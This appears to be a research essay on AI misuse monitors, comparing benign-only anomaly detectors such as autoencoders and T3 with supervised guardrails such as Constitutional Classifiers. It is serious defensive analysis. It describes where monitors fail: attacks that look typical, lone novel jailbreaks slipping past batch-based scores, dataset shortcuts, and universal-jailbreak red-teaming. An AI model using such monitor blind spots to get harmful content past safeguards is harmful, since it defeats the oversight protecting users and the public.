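# Do benign-only anomaly detectors hold up better than supervised classifiers when AI misuse monitors meet new kinds of attack?

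## How a monitor detects misuse with and without labelled attacks

A misuse monitor reads the inputs, outputs or internal activity of a deployed AI model and flags use that is likely to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as help with breaking into a computer network, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model help anyway. The monitor is meant to catch misuse when refusal training fails. Broadly, engineers can either train a monitor on examples labelled benign or malicious, or train it on benign examples alone and have it flag whatever departs from them. Experiments on network intrusion suggest that benign-only detectors lose less accuracy when a new type of attack appears. If that pattern is real, the reason must lie in how the two kinds compute their scores and what each needs beforehand.

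### What a monitor reads

The most obvious thing for a monitor to examine is text. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company runs several classifiers at once, each for one type of policy violation, on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) going into and coming out of its Claude models. Some of these classifiers are prompted judges, which are general language models that follow a written instruction to decide whether a conversation is harmful. Others are language models that Anthropic has fine-tuned for the job.

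Having a second language model read every step of a conversation is slow and takes a lot of computation. An activation probe needs much less. It is a small classifier whose inputs are activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that the monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It produces a harm score between 0 and 1 after every token, so it can raise an alarm halfway through an answer. With the alarm level set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test set, against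 72.7% for a language model reading the text. The comparison probably favours the probe somewhat, since the same annotation procedure labelled both its training data and the test set.

Some misuse is visible only across an account's activity as a whole. An automated influence operation, for example, may consist of thousands of messages, none of them objectionable alone. Anthropic therefore summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together. Its investigators also compare spikes in an account's activity with typical usage. This comparison is a crude benign-only detector, because it requires knowledge of ordinary behaviour but no examples of attacks.

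### Why labels for a new attack come late

Somebody has to notice an attack and judge it harmful before anyone can label it, and a classifier usually needs more than one example. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guardrail (a classifier that screens conversations) surrounded by software agents that search live traffic for new forms of jailbreak and new categories of harm. The system retrains the guardrail only after confirming such a failure, so a new attack has already got past the guardrail when its first label appears. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) uses both its own internal feedback and outside material. It collects published jailbreak datasets and summarises new research papers at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly, so the external part of the update has to wait for publication and then for the next round.

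Many guardrails are trained on a fixed dataset and are not updated after deployment, as *DARWIN* (2026) points out. *Rapid Response* (2024) assumed a delay before guards are updated and tested how few examples of a new jailbreak are enough to adapt one. Fine-tuning the guard on a handful of examples substantially reduced the success rate of attacks, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests. This method still requires someone to supply examples of the new attack.

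This problem is older in network security, where an attack that matches no known pattern is called a zero-day attack. *Utilising Deep Learning Techniques for Effective Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Hindy, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier measurement in which such attacks went undetected for ten months on average. Of the 18 attacks in that measurement, 11 were previously unknown.

In most fields that use anomaly detection, defenders can't produce the missing examples themselves. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, note that real anomalies are infrequent or very costly, as when an industrial machine fails, and that generating them on purpose is mostly not an option. Language models are an exception, because an attack on one is only text. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe largely on conversations from an automated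 attacker, itself a language model, which achieved 84 of 100 harmful objectives against the target model within 256 queries each. But this attacker works from a catalogue of tactics in its instructions and several published attack methods, so it produces labelled variations on existing ideas with little effort. It may also find new ideas, but not necessarily the ones real attackers will find next.

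### Two ways of scoring an input

A supervised classifier is a detector trained on examples labelled benign or malicious. It estimates the probability p that an input is malicious. During training, the loss is −log p for each malicious example and −log(1 − p) for each benign one, and an optimiser adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the total. Alfano and colleagues use this loss, called cross-entropy, for their probe.

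A little probability theory makes plain what such a classifier depends on. Write b(x) for how densely benign inputs occur around x, a(x) for how densely attacks do, and π for the share of attacks among all inputs. Bayes' rule gives

P(malicious | x) = π·a(x) / (π·a(x) + (1 − π)·b(x)).

A well-trained classifier approximates this ratio without estimating a and b separately, with a(x) based on the attacks in its training data. If a new attack falls in a region where benign inputs are fairly common and the training data contained no attacks, a(x) is close to zero and the classifier rates the attack harmless. Where the training data contained no benign inputs or attacks, the formula doesn't determine the score, which depends instead on how the network extrapolates.

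A benign-only detector, also known as a one-class or novelty detector, learns from normal examples without using a(x) and flags departures from them. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point where the density of normal data is at or below some threshold τ, which in the notation above is b(x) ≤ τ. Some methods don't estimate that density directly. However, *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2023), following an earlier textbook, states that virtually all methods build some model of normal patterns and score an input by its deviation from that model.

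A benign-only detector still makes an assumption about attacks. Ruff and colleagues point out that several well-known methods implicitly treat anomalies as equally likely anywhere in the space of possible inputs. If a(x) in Bayes' rule is constant, the probability of malice rises as b(x) falls, so ranking inputs by that probability is the same as ranking them by rarity. Using a benign-only detector therefore means replacing a specific assumption about attacks, drawn from past examples, with the vague one that they could be anywhere. Which assumption works better depends on how closely future attacks resemble past ones. Ruff and colleagues accept that an informed assumption can improve detection if it is faithful to the real anomalies, but they doubt that labelled anomalies are ever fully representative, because anything that isn't normal counts as an anomaly.

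The literature often calls benign-only training "unsupervised", but someone still has to confirm that the training data is benign. In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection*, Rasyidi, Alhussein and colleagues (2025) train their unsupervised models only on records that the benchmark has labelled normal. They warn that if enough attacks slip in among those records, a detector can learn to treat malicious traffic as normal. An operator training on the logs of a deployed chatbot has no such labels, and the logs will contain some misuse that nobody caught.

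### Autoencoders and their relatives

The benign-only detector that recurs most often in this debate is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and rebuild it from the compressed form. It has two parts. An encoder E turns the input x, a list of d numbers, into a shorter list of k numbers, and a decoder D turns the short list back into d numbers. Training minimises the reconstruction error

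||x − D(E(x))||²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between each number in the input and its rebuilt counterpart. (Some writers, among them Charte, Charte and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis on the use of autoencoders for representation learning*, divide by d to get a mean.) The short list in the middle is a bottleneck. The network can't copy everything through it, so it has to exploit regularities in its training data, such as one number usually being predictable from another. An input that breaks those regularities comes out badly rebuilt, and the size of the error serves as its anomaly score.

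For example, suppose every input is a pair of numbers (x1, x2) that are nearly equal in normal use. If the encoder and decoder are linear, the autoencoder is, as Hindy and colleagues note, equivalent to principal components analysis, a classical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Here that direction is the diagonal x1 = x2, so the encoder keeps only the average of the pair and the decoder outputs it twice. The pair (3, 3) becomes 3 and then (3, 3), with error 0. The pair (3, 1) becomes 2 and then (2, 2), with error (3 − 2)² + (1 − 2)² = 2. In general the error is (x1 − x2)²/2. If 95% of benign pairs have an error of at most 0.5, meaning that their two numbers differ by at most 1, then 0.5 is a reasonable threshold and the detector flags (3, 1).

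If a supervised linear classifier in the same example is trained on attacks that all resemble (3, 1), with the first number larger than the second, it will score inputs roughly by x1 − x2.

| Input | Rebuilt copy | Reconstruction error | Classifier's score, x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), normal | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1), known type of attack | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 3), new type of attack | (2, 2) | 2 | −2 |
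| (9, 9), another new type | (9, 9) | 0 | 0 |

The classifier gives the new attack (1, 3) the lowest score in the table, below normal use, while the autoencoder flags it as readily as the old one. This shows why benign-only detection might cope better with new attacks. But the autoencoder misses the attack in the last row, (9, 9). That pair may lie far outside anything in the training data, yet it fits the rule the autoencoder has learned, so the autoencoder rebuilds it perfectly. Ruff and colleagues list this as a known weakness of reconstruction methods, since the structure a model learns from normal data can also give a good reconstruction of some anomalies. A classifier with a suitable boundary could learn to catch attacks like (9, 9) from labelled examples, whereas this autoencoder would still miss them however much normal data it was trained on.

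Other benign-only methods would handle (9, 9) differently. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary directly, without rebuilding its inputs. Hindy and colleagues describe how it maps the normal examples into a new space and finds the flat surface that is as far as possible from the origin while keeping the examples on the side away from the origin. In the original input space, this surface typically becomes a closed boundary around the normal data, and the method treats anything outside it as abnormal.

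Distance-based scores are simpler still. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes them as measuring how far an input lies from reference points, such as the centre of a class of normal examples. If both numbers in every normal pair lie between 0 and 5, the pair (9, 9) is far from the centre and scores high. A harmless pair with unusually large numbers would also score high. The choice of method determines which departures from normal count, so two benign-only detectors can classify the same input differently.

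### Thresholds, measures and tests

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a monitor's scores into decisions. They usually fix a tolerable false-positive rate, which is the share of benign inputs wrongly flagged, and set the threshold from benign data. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) sets it at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in a benign calibration set, where α is the tolerated false-positive rate. With α = 0.05, about 5% of the calibration inputs score above the threshold. Supervised classifiers commonly get their thresholds the same way, as the probe of Alfano and colleagues does, so they also depend on a sample of normal use, even though they are trained on labelled attacks.

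The detector's recall, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks it catches at its threshold. Another common measure for comparing detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if four benign inputs score 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two attacks score 0.3 and 2, the attack scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of one attack and one benign input, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

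The other common measure, the false-positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of benign inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of attacks. With only two attacks, that means catching both. The threshold must then drop below 0.3, so the benign input at 0.4 is also flagged and the false-positive rate is one in four. Few operators would accept a monitor that stops a quarter of legitimate requests, even with an AUROC as high as 0.875.

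AUROC summarises performance over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals on twelve families of jailbreak. In some cases, a detector had a high AUROC but missed most of a family at a strict threshold. They recommend reporting recall for each attack family at a fixed, low false-positive rate, with 1% as their stricter setting. Even at 1%, a service would get ten thousand false alarms from a million harmless conversations.

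These measures show how well a detector handles new attacks only if the test contains some. A held-out attack test removes one attack type or dataset from the training data and then tests the detector on it. To test a supervised classifier this way, researchers might retrain it without any examples of password guessing, measure how much password guessing it still catches, and repeat this for each attack type. A benign-only detector has no attacks in its training data to remove, so Hindy and colleagues train on normal traffic and treat each attack class in turn as a zero-day.

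Holding out whole datasets from training is a stricter test than holding out single attack types. If the attack types all come from one dataset, a classifier may still be able to use a dataset shortcut, a feature such as length or formatting that reveals which dataset an example came from. The classifier can then predict the example's label without detecting any harm. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) criticises earlier work on detecting malicious prompts for holding out attack types but training and testing within the same datasets.

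A held-out attack test imitates attack shift, a change in the kinds of attack a monitor meets. Benign shift is a change in legitimate use, as when users take up new tasks, write in other languages or paste in longer documents. In Bayes' rule, attack shift alters a(x) and benign shift alters b(x). With a fixed threshold, attack shift alone can lower recall but doesn't change the false-positive rate. Benign shift can multiply false alarms even when nobody attacks. The standard tests mostly ignore benign shift. Hindy and colleagues, for example, shuffle each dataset's normal traffic before using three quarters for training and one quarter for testing, so the two portions are alike.

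Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to benign prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users. For a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's internal representations with stored benign and malicious examples, the false-positive rate on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. A supervised linear probe on one of those models reached 19.8%. Supervised training did not prevent the increase because the probe's threshold was also set on Dolly, which was not representative of the ToxicChat prompts.

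Benign shift poses an additional problem for benign-only detectors. Ruff and colleagues illustrate it with a detector that treats cats as normal. A dog, a cat of a rare breed and a cat of a new breed can all land in a region where normal data are rare. The detector is meant to find only the dog, but methods that score rarity treat all three the same way. They can therefore flag a legitimate user with a novel task, who corresponds to the cat of a new breed, as if that user were an attacker.

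### The older meaning of "misuse detection"

The term "misuse detection" causes confusion because it has a narrower meaning in network security, where it means matching activity against known attacks and is the opposite of anomaly detection. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* still uses the terms this way: misuse detection compares traffic to known malicious signatures, and anomaly detection compares it to a benign baseline. In writing about AI, misuse is what the user does, and a misuse monitor may use either method. It can therefore be benign-only, though "benign-only misuse monitor" would be nearly a contradiction in the older vocabulary.

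The distinction goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Denning hypothesised that exploiting a computer's vulnerabilities involves abnormal use of it, so a system that keeps statistical profiles of its users could spot intruders when their behaviour departed from those profiles. For instance, someone guessing passwords produces an unusual number of failed logins. Denning also considered looking for the exploitation of known flaws instead, but objected that this would miss attacks on flaws nobody suspected. Most later arguments for benign-only detection are versions of that objection.

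The two approaches already had their present names in *Data Mining Approaches for Intrusion Detection* (Lee and Stolfo, 1998), which includes an early test on several types of attack left out of the training data. Lee and Stolfo used records of the system calls (requests to the operating system) made by the mail program sendmail, some from normal runs and some from attacks. A rule-learning program produced two kinds of rule set. One described normal sequences of calls and treated everything else as abnormal, and the other did the reverse. Each record's score was the percentage of its regions that looked abnormal.

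With sequences of eleven calls, the gap between the normal record and the lowest-scoring attack was 3.4 percentage points under the rules for normal behaviour and 0.9 under the rules for abnormal behaviour. With sequences of seven calls, the gaps were 1.9 and 0.7. The abnormal-behaviour rules did well on attacks of the types in their training data and poorly on the others, as expected from Denning's objection. The experiment was small, with eleven attack records from one program. The rules for normal behaviour were also not strictly benign-only, because both rule sets were learned from labelled data that included attacks. The two sets differed mainly in which kind of behaviour they described.

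## The case for learning only what normal use looks like

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, apply to language models an argument like Denning's objection that a search for known flaws misses attacks on unknown ones. They argue that supervised classifiers give attackers a lasting advantage, because an attacker needs to find only one form of prompt that the training data did not cover, while defenders have to keep extending their catalogue of harmful patterns without knowing whether it is complete. Modelling acceptable use doesn't require such a catalogue or a guess about what the next attack will look like.

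Benign examples are also easier to get than attacks. Ganguly and colleagues assembled about 40,000 safe prompts from public datasets, and their detector reached an AUROC of about 0.9 with only 1,000 of them. Labelled attacks may add little even when they are available. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), adding unsafe examples to the training data of an autoencoder otherwise trained only on benign ones did not consistently improve its performance.

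This helps only if new attacks differ visibly from normal use. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2020) state that assumption for network intrusion in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape*, where they say an ongoing attack must produce observable anomalies in whatever the detector measures. They add that anomaly detectors usually raise more false alarms than systems that match known attacks, and recommend running both together. In their comparison of 17 algorithms on 11 datasets, attacks whose behaviour is unstable or spread out, such as worms and botnets (groups of hijacked computers), were harder to detect than other attacks.

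A benign-only detector doesn't remove the attacker's advantage either. Someone who knows the detector is running still needs only one harmful prompt that scores as normal. The detector changes how hard it is to find one.

### Autoencoders for unknown network attacks

The autoencoder that Hindy and colleagues built to detect zero-day attacks is a good early example of the approach. It compresses 18 numbers describing a network connection into 9, then tries to reconstruct the original 18. They trained it on the benign traffic in CICIDS2017, a five-day recording that also contains many kinds of attack. The table shows the share of benign traffic and of each of four attack classes that it flagged at three reconstruction-error thresholds. Hulk and SlowHTTPTest are tools for overloading a web server, and port scanning is a search for ways into a computer.

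| Threshold | Benign | Hulk | Port scanning | Botnet | SlowHTTPTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4.8% | 98.2% | 28.4% | 17.8% | 24.0% |
| 0.10 | 9.5% | 98.3% | 75.2% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| 0.05 | 18.9% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 66.9% | 39.0% |

Hulk traffic is so unlike normal traffic that the threshold hardly matters. Port scans differ only slightly from normal traffic, so the detector misses most of them unless it also flags a lot of benign traffic. The best detection rates that Hindy and colleagues highlight for this dataset, between 90% and 99.7%, all come from the lowest threshold, at which the detector flags almost a fifth of benign connections.

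The experiment shows that a detector can catch attacks without having seen any, but it doesn't show that such a detector does better than a supervised classifier. On CICIDS2017, Hindy and colleagues compared their autoencoder only with a one-class support vector machine, which is also a benign-only method. The support vector machine also caught the conspicuous attacks but did worse on the subtler ones. On an older dataset, NSL-KDD, they added published results from earlier autoencoder detectors, but none from a supervised classifier.

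### How Trust The Typical scores a prompt

*Trust The Typical* presents the most developed version of this position for language models, a benign-only detection method called T3. T3 uses a prompt's position relative to its neighbours, with no autoencoder or reconstruction error. Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) developed this technique for images in *Forte*.

The word "typical" comes from information theory. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a random sample can lie in a thin shell around its average. For a bell-shaped distribution with 1,024 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1, the distance from the centre is about 32, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. A point at the centre would therefore be unlike anything in the sample. Ganguly and colleagues found such a shell in 10,000 safe prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions for language models.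 A good detector should therefore check whether a prompt lies where safe prompts lie, rather than how close it is to their average.

A prompt first goes through three sentence encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2). Each is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings usually end up close together. For each encoder, T3 then draws a ball around every safe prompt in a reference set. The ball reaches as far as that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the set, so the balls are small where safe prompts crowd together and large where they are sparse. T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt, but the radius of this one depends on the other new prompts in the same batch. With m reference prompts, the four statistics are:

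- **Precision:** 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one reference ball, otherwise 0.
- **Density:** the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k × m.
- **Recall:** the share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's own ball.
- **Coverage:** 1 if the new prompt's own ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0.

(This "recall" is unrelated to a detector's recall.)

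T3 computes four statistics from each of three encoders, which gives twelve numbers per prompt. To learn what these numbers look like in normal use, it splits the safe prompts in half and treats one half as the reference set and the other as new arrivals. It then models the resulting numbers with either a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, or a one-class support vector machine. A new prompt gets a high anomaly score if its twelve numbers fit the model badly.

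For example, suppose that embeddings are points on a line, the reference prompts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and k is 1. Every reference ball then has a radius of 1. Three new prompts arrive, at 1.5, 10 and 10.4. The prompt at 1.5 lies inside the balls around 1 and 2, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/(1 × 4) = 0.5. The prompt at 10 lies in no reference ball, and its own ball, with a radius of 0.4, contains no reference prompt, so all four of its statistics are 0.

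Now suppose the prompt at 10.4 never arrived. The nearest new prompt to 10 is then the one at 1.5, so the ball around 10 has a radius of 8.5. That ball contains the reference prompts at 2 and 3, which raises recall from 0 to 0.5 and coverage from 0 to 1. The prompt at 10 is as strange as before, but two of its four statistics are now much more normal because no similar prompt arrived with it.

### Results on toxic text, attacks and other languages

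T3's most striking results are on toxic and hateful text. Ganguly and colleagues report that, at 95% recall, T3 with the one-class support vector machine had a false-positive rate of 2.0% on OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive posts, and 3.5% on Davidson, a benchmark of hate speech. The "best baseline", a supervised guardrail called DuoGuard, had rates of 75.2% and 61.7% in their report.

Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, did better than DuoGuard, with rates of 51.7% and 10.7% on the same two benchmarks. On a third, Civil Comments, its rate was 14.1%, better than T3's 17.2%. T3's results also seem to depend heavily on the encoder. In a further comparison using a four-billion-parameter embedding model, its rate on OffensEval was 41.1%.

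These rates also appear to be the share of attacks missed when the threshold lets 95% of safe prompts through, not the share of safe prompts flagged. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) describes this as the usual measure in out-of-distribution detection. In one test with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the reported rate was 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of safe prompts. In another, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, the reported rate of 22.17% matches 133 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of safe ones. On this reading, T3 catches 98% of the harmful posts in OffensEval while flagging 5% of safe prompts. That is still a very good result, but an operator who expected 2% false alarms would get 5%. The rates below are therefore called miss rates.

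On benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks, T3's advantage is much less clear. The table compares the AUROC of T3's two versions with that of PolyGuard, a supervised guardrail.

| Benchmark | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class support vector machine | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.867 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.807 |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.860 |
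| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.790 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 0.850 |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.801 |

PolyGuard has the higher AUROC on four of the six benchmarks. T3's stronger version has a lower miss rate than PolyGuard on every benchmark except BeaverTails, but it still missed 15.8% of the harmful prompts on AdvBench and between 45% and 81% on the others. On HarmBench, T3 missed at least 58.5%, while a version of the supervised model Llama Guard 3 with continuous scores missed 36.0%. T3's better result on AdvBench may be weak evidence, since *The AI Safety Illusion* questions whether AdvBench and HarmBench represent real attacks well.

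T3's results were very steady across languages. On RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in 14 languages, its AUROC with the one-class support vector machine stayed between 0.977 and 0.982, while DuoGuard's ranged from 0.825 in Russian to 0.993 in French. Ganguly and colleagues say that T3 was trained only on English, but their appendix lists the training data for this test as prompts from OpenAssistant, which contains conversations in many languages. They also didn't compare harmful prompts with harmless ones in the same language, so it is unclear how many ordinary requests in Japanese, for instance, T3 would flag. The tests on specialised subjects have a similar limitation. T3 reached an AUROC above 0.99 on harmful prompts about coding and human resources, but the safe prompts were general ones.

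### Whether an attack has to be atypical

Ganguly and colleagues write that adversarial prompts must deviate from typical language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in ordinary wording, because only unusually worded ones could then get past it. In the paper, they even call such prompts out-of-distribution by definition. On their conference poster, they write only that harmful prompts "tend to deviate", which is easier to defend.

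Some of the paper's results contradict the stronger claim. For comparison with T3, the paper also scored prompts by Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the centre of the safe prompts, adjusted for how much those prompts vary in each direction. The AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, far below chance. By this measure, harmful prompts were usually more ordinary than safe ones. That makes some sense for AdvBench, whose requests are short, plainly worded instructions that differ from Alpaca's mainly in what they ask for.

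T3 does far better than this on AdvBench, so typicality clearly depends on how it is measured. Part of the improvement probably comes from recall and coverage, the two statistics that depend on the rest of the batch. A benchmark supplies hundreds or thousands of harmful texts at once, and many of them resemble each other. Like the points at 10 and 10.4, similar texts have small balls around them because they are close together, so few safe prompts fall inside. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, the miss rate on four benchmarks rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. They conclude that each statistic captures something different. They may be right, but the drop also suggests that T3 would do worse on an attack that arrives alone. The first person to use a new jailbreak may well be the only one using it, and this is the case where, according to the argument from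 the attacker's advantage, benign-only detection should help most.

The mathematical guarantees for T3 have the same limitation. Ganguly and colleagues prove that, in large samples, average coverage is lower for harmful prompts than for safe ones whenever the two have different distributions, even if they occupy the same region. With k = 1 and equally many reference and new prompts, average coverage approaches 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632, when the distributions are identical. Suppose instead that half of the harmful prompts fall where safe prompts are half as dense as harmful ones, and the other half where safe prompts are one and a half times as dense. Average coverage is then

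1 − (e^(−0.5) + e^(−1.5))/2 ≈ 0.585.

Over thousands of prompts, an average coverage of 0.585 is easy to distinguish from one of 0.632. But a single prompt's coverage is either 0 or 1, so such a small difference in averages barely helps to identify which kind of prompt it is.

Batch size could also matter in deployment. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, and had it check unfinished answers about every 20 tokens in batches of 32. The checks slowed generation by at most 6%, but they give no detection rates for batches of that size. For safe prompts, the expected value of the recall statistic is k/n, where n is the number of new prompts in the batch, so a model fitted to large batches would probably need refitting for small ones.

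Ganguly and colleagues test T3 on one attack designed to look innocent, HILL, which turns harmful demands into questions from someone who seems to be studying the subject. After training on 1,250 safe prompts from the Dolly collection, T3 separated 46 HILL prompts from 250 other Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. This is evidence that a polite educational framing does not automatically make a harmful prompt look typical. However, all 46 HILL prompts came from the same rewriting method and none of the safe ones did, so T3 may have detected the style of the rewriting rather than the harm. A test on harmless questions in the same style would have shown which.

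### Safe and harmful texts from different datasets

The same doubt applies to most of T3's results. According to the main text, the safe prompts come from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, all collections of instructions and conversations. The appendix adds Anthropic's hh-rlhf, even though Ganguly and colleagues say elsewhere that its supposedly safe responses include lists of profanities. The harmful texts come from other datasets, including social media posts from OffensEval and Davidson. A detector could therefore do well through a dataset shortcut, by learning that instructions to a chatbot don't read like tweets. It would then flag harmless tweets as well.

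T3 could use such a shortcut more easily than the guardrails it is compared with, because its safe training prompts come from the same datasets as the safe test prompts. DuoGuard and PolyGuard were already trained and had not been adjusted to these safe datasets.

Other benign-only detectors learned from the same safe prompts and could have used the same shortcut, but they did much worse than T3, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. On the toxicity benchmarks, scoring a prompt by its distance from its nearest safe neighbours gave an AUROC of only 0.77 to 0.84. The difference between the datasets is evidently not large enough for every method to exploit. T3 may still exploit it better than the others, because recall and coverage respond to harmful texts that cluster together, as texts from one source often do.

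A convincing reply to this objection would take safe and harmful prompts from the same source. Ganguly and colleagues took harmful prompts from the human-labelled part of WildGuardMix, but their safe prompts again came from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, even though WildGuardMix has labelled prompts of both kinds. T3's better version had an AUROC of 0.888 and a miss rate of 36.6% on this test, compared with 0.784 and 76.9% for PolyGuard, but the mismatch in sources means the objection still stands. They also counted every prompt marked as adversarial as harmful, so flagging a harmless question written as a jailbreak counted as a success.

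Two of their other tests do use a single source. The first takes pairs of responses from hh-rlhf and treats the one human raters preferred as safe and the one they rejected as harmful. T3 and every other method did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the data. The two responses may differ by a single word, and raters can reject a response that isn't harmful, so the result is weak evidence of how well these methods detect misuse.

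The second is more informative. OR-Bench measures over-refusal, the tendency to refuse safe requests that sound dangerous. Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 of its safe prompts and tested it on 1,500 other safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. With the one-class support vector machine, T3 had an AUROC of 0.934, almost the same as DuoGuard's 0.931. With a Gaussian mixture, it had a miss rate of 22.2%, against 43.5% for DuoGuard and 14.8% for Llama Guard 3. Ganguly and colleagues describe the outcome as a 75% reduction in over-refusals. But if the reported rates are miss rates, the thresholds made every detector refuse about 5% of the safe prompts, and the detectors differed in how many toxic prompts they missed.

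When both kinds of prompt come from one benchmark, T3's very large lead over DuoGuard on OffensEval shrinks to a near tie in AUROC. T3 also had thousands of examples of the borderline prompts in the test, which an operator would have to collect first. Even so, it matched a supervised guardrail without training on any harmful prompts, and a difference between datasets can't easily explain that.

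## The case for teaching a monitor what misuse is

A misuse monitor is meant to catch harm, and rarity is only a rough sign of harm. A request for help producing a nerve agent can be worded in an ordinary way, and a harmless request, such as one for a sonnet about tax law, may be one that nobody has made before. Supporters of supervised classifiers want a monitor to learn to recognize harm directly, from examples labelled by content and purpose.

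One answer to Denning's objection about unknown flaws is that a language model can write thousands of labelled examples of harmful requests and answers from a description of the harm, before any real attack occurs. A new jailbreak is also usually a new way of asking for the same harmful information, and the model's answer has to contain that information for the attack to succeed. A classifier that recognises the information could therefore catch a jailbreak whose form is entirely new.

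### From written rules to training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put this idea into practice at Anthropic. Their method starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to restrict and which to permit. Their chemical-weapons constitution restricts topics such as obtaining and purifying certain chemicals, and permits topics such as common medicines and school chemistry. It also permits harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as requests for help with ransomware or counterfeit money, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons.

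A language model without refusal training then writes requests for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes any refusals. Augmentation multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these methods. Each rewritten example keeps its label because its meaning stays the same. Finally, Sharma and colleagues add ordinary harmless requests and answers collected from contractors.

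For an early prototype, they also had a model invent attacks from descriptions of known techniques. They dropped this step from a later version because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the restricted categories and made the training data noisy.

Adding examples generated from the rules about harmless content improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the classifiers in the comparison already had the contractors' harmless data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier built in a similar way, has a dataset of about 1.26 million examples. Only 35% are harmful, while 48% are harmless requests that come close to breaking a particular rule and 17% are everyday harmless requests. A benign-only detector could also learn from the harmless examples near the boundary, but its training data would not include anything that marks where the boundary lies.

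### How the two classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues use the generated data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier judges the user's prompt as a whole. The output classifier estimates, after each token the model writes, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Stopping is irreversible, which complicates training. Suppose the output classifier gives the first three tokens of a harmless answer scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the system stops at the second token, and the low third score comes too late to help. Sharma and colleagues therefore train on a mixture of the current score s and the highest score so far:

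p(t) = (1 − ω)·s(t) + ω·max(s(1), …, s(t)).

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At the third token, p is 0.2 when ω is 0, 0.45 when ω is 0.5, and 0.7 when ω is 1. By the end of training, the classifier is penalized for an early false alarm at every later token. Using only the highest score from the start would make training unstable, because a single token would determine how the classifier's weights change.

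An output classifier could also fail by flagging a response after the harmful part has reached the user. In a test on 10,000 attack outputs, this happened in about 1.2% of attempts.

### What attackers achieved

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with red teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 people and estimate that 183 actively participated. The red teamers tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. A trick that works on only one question is much less dangerous, because someone trying to build a weapon would need help with many steps.

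The red teamers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer they got against the details an unguarded model typically gives, and the answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. Payments rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000.

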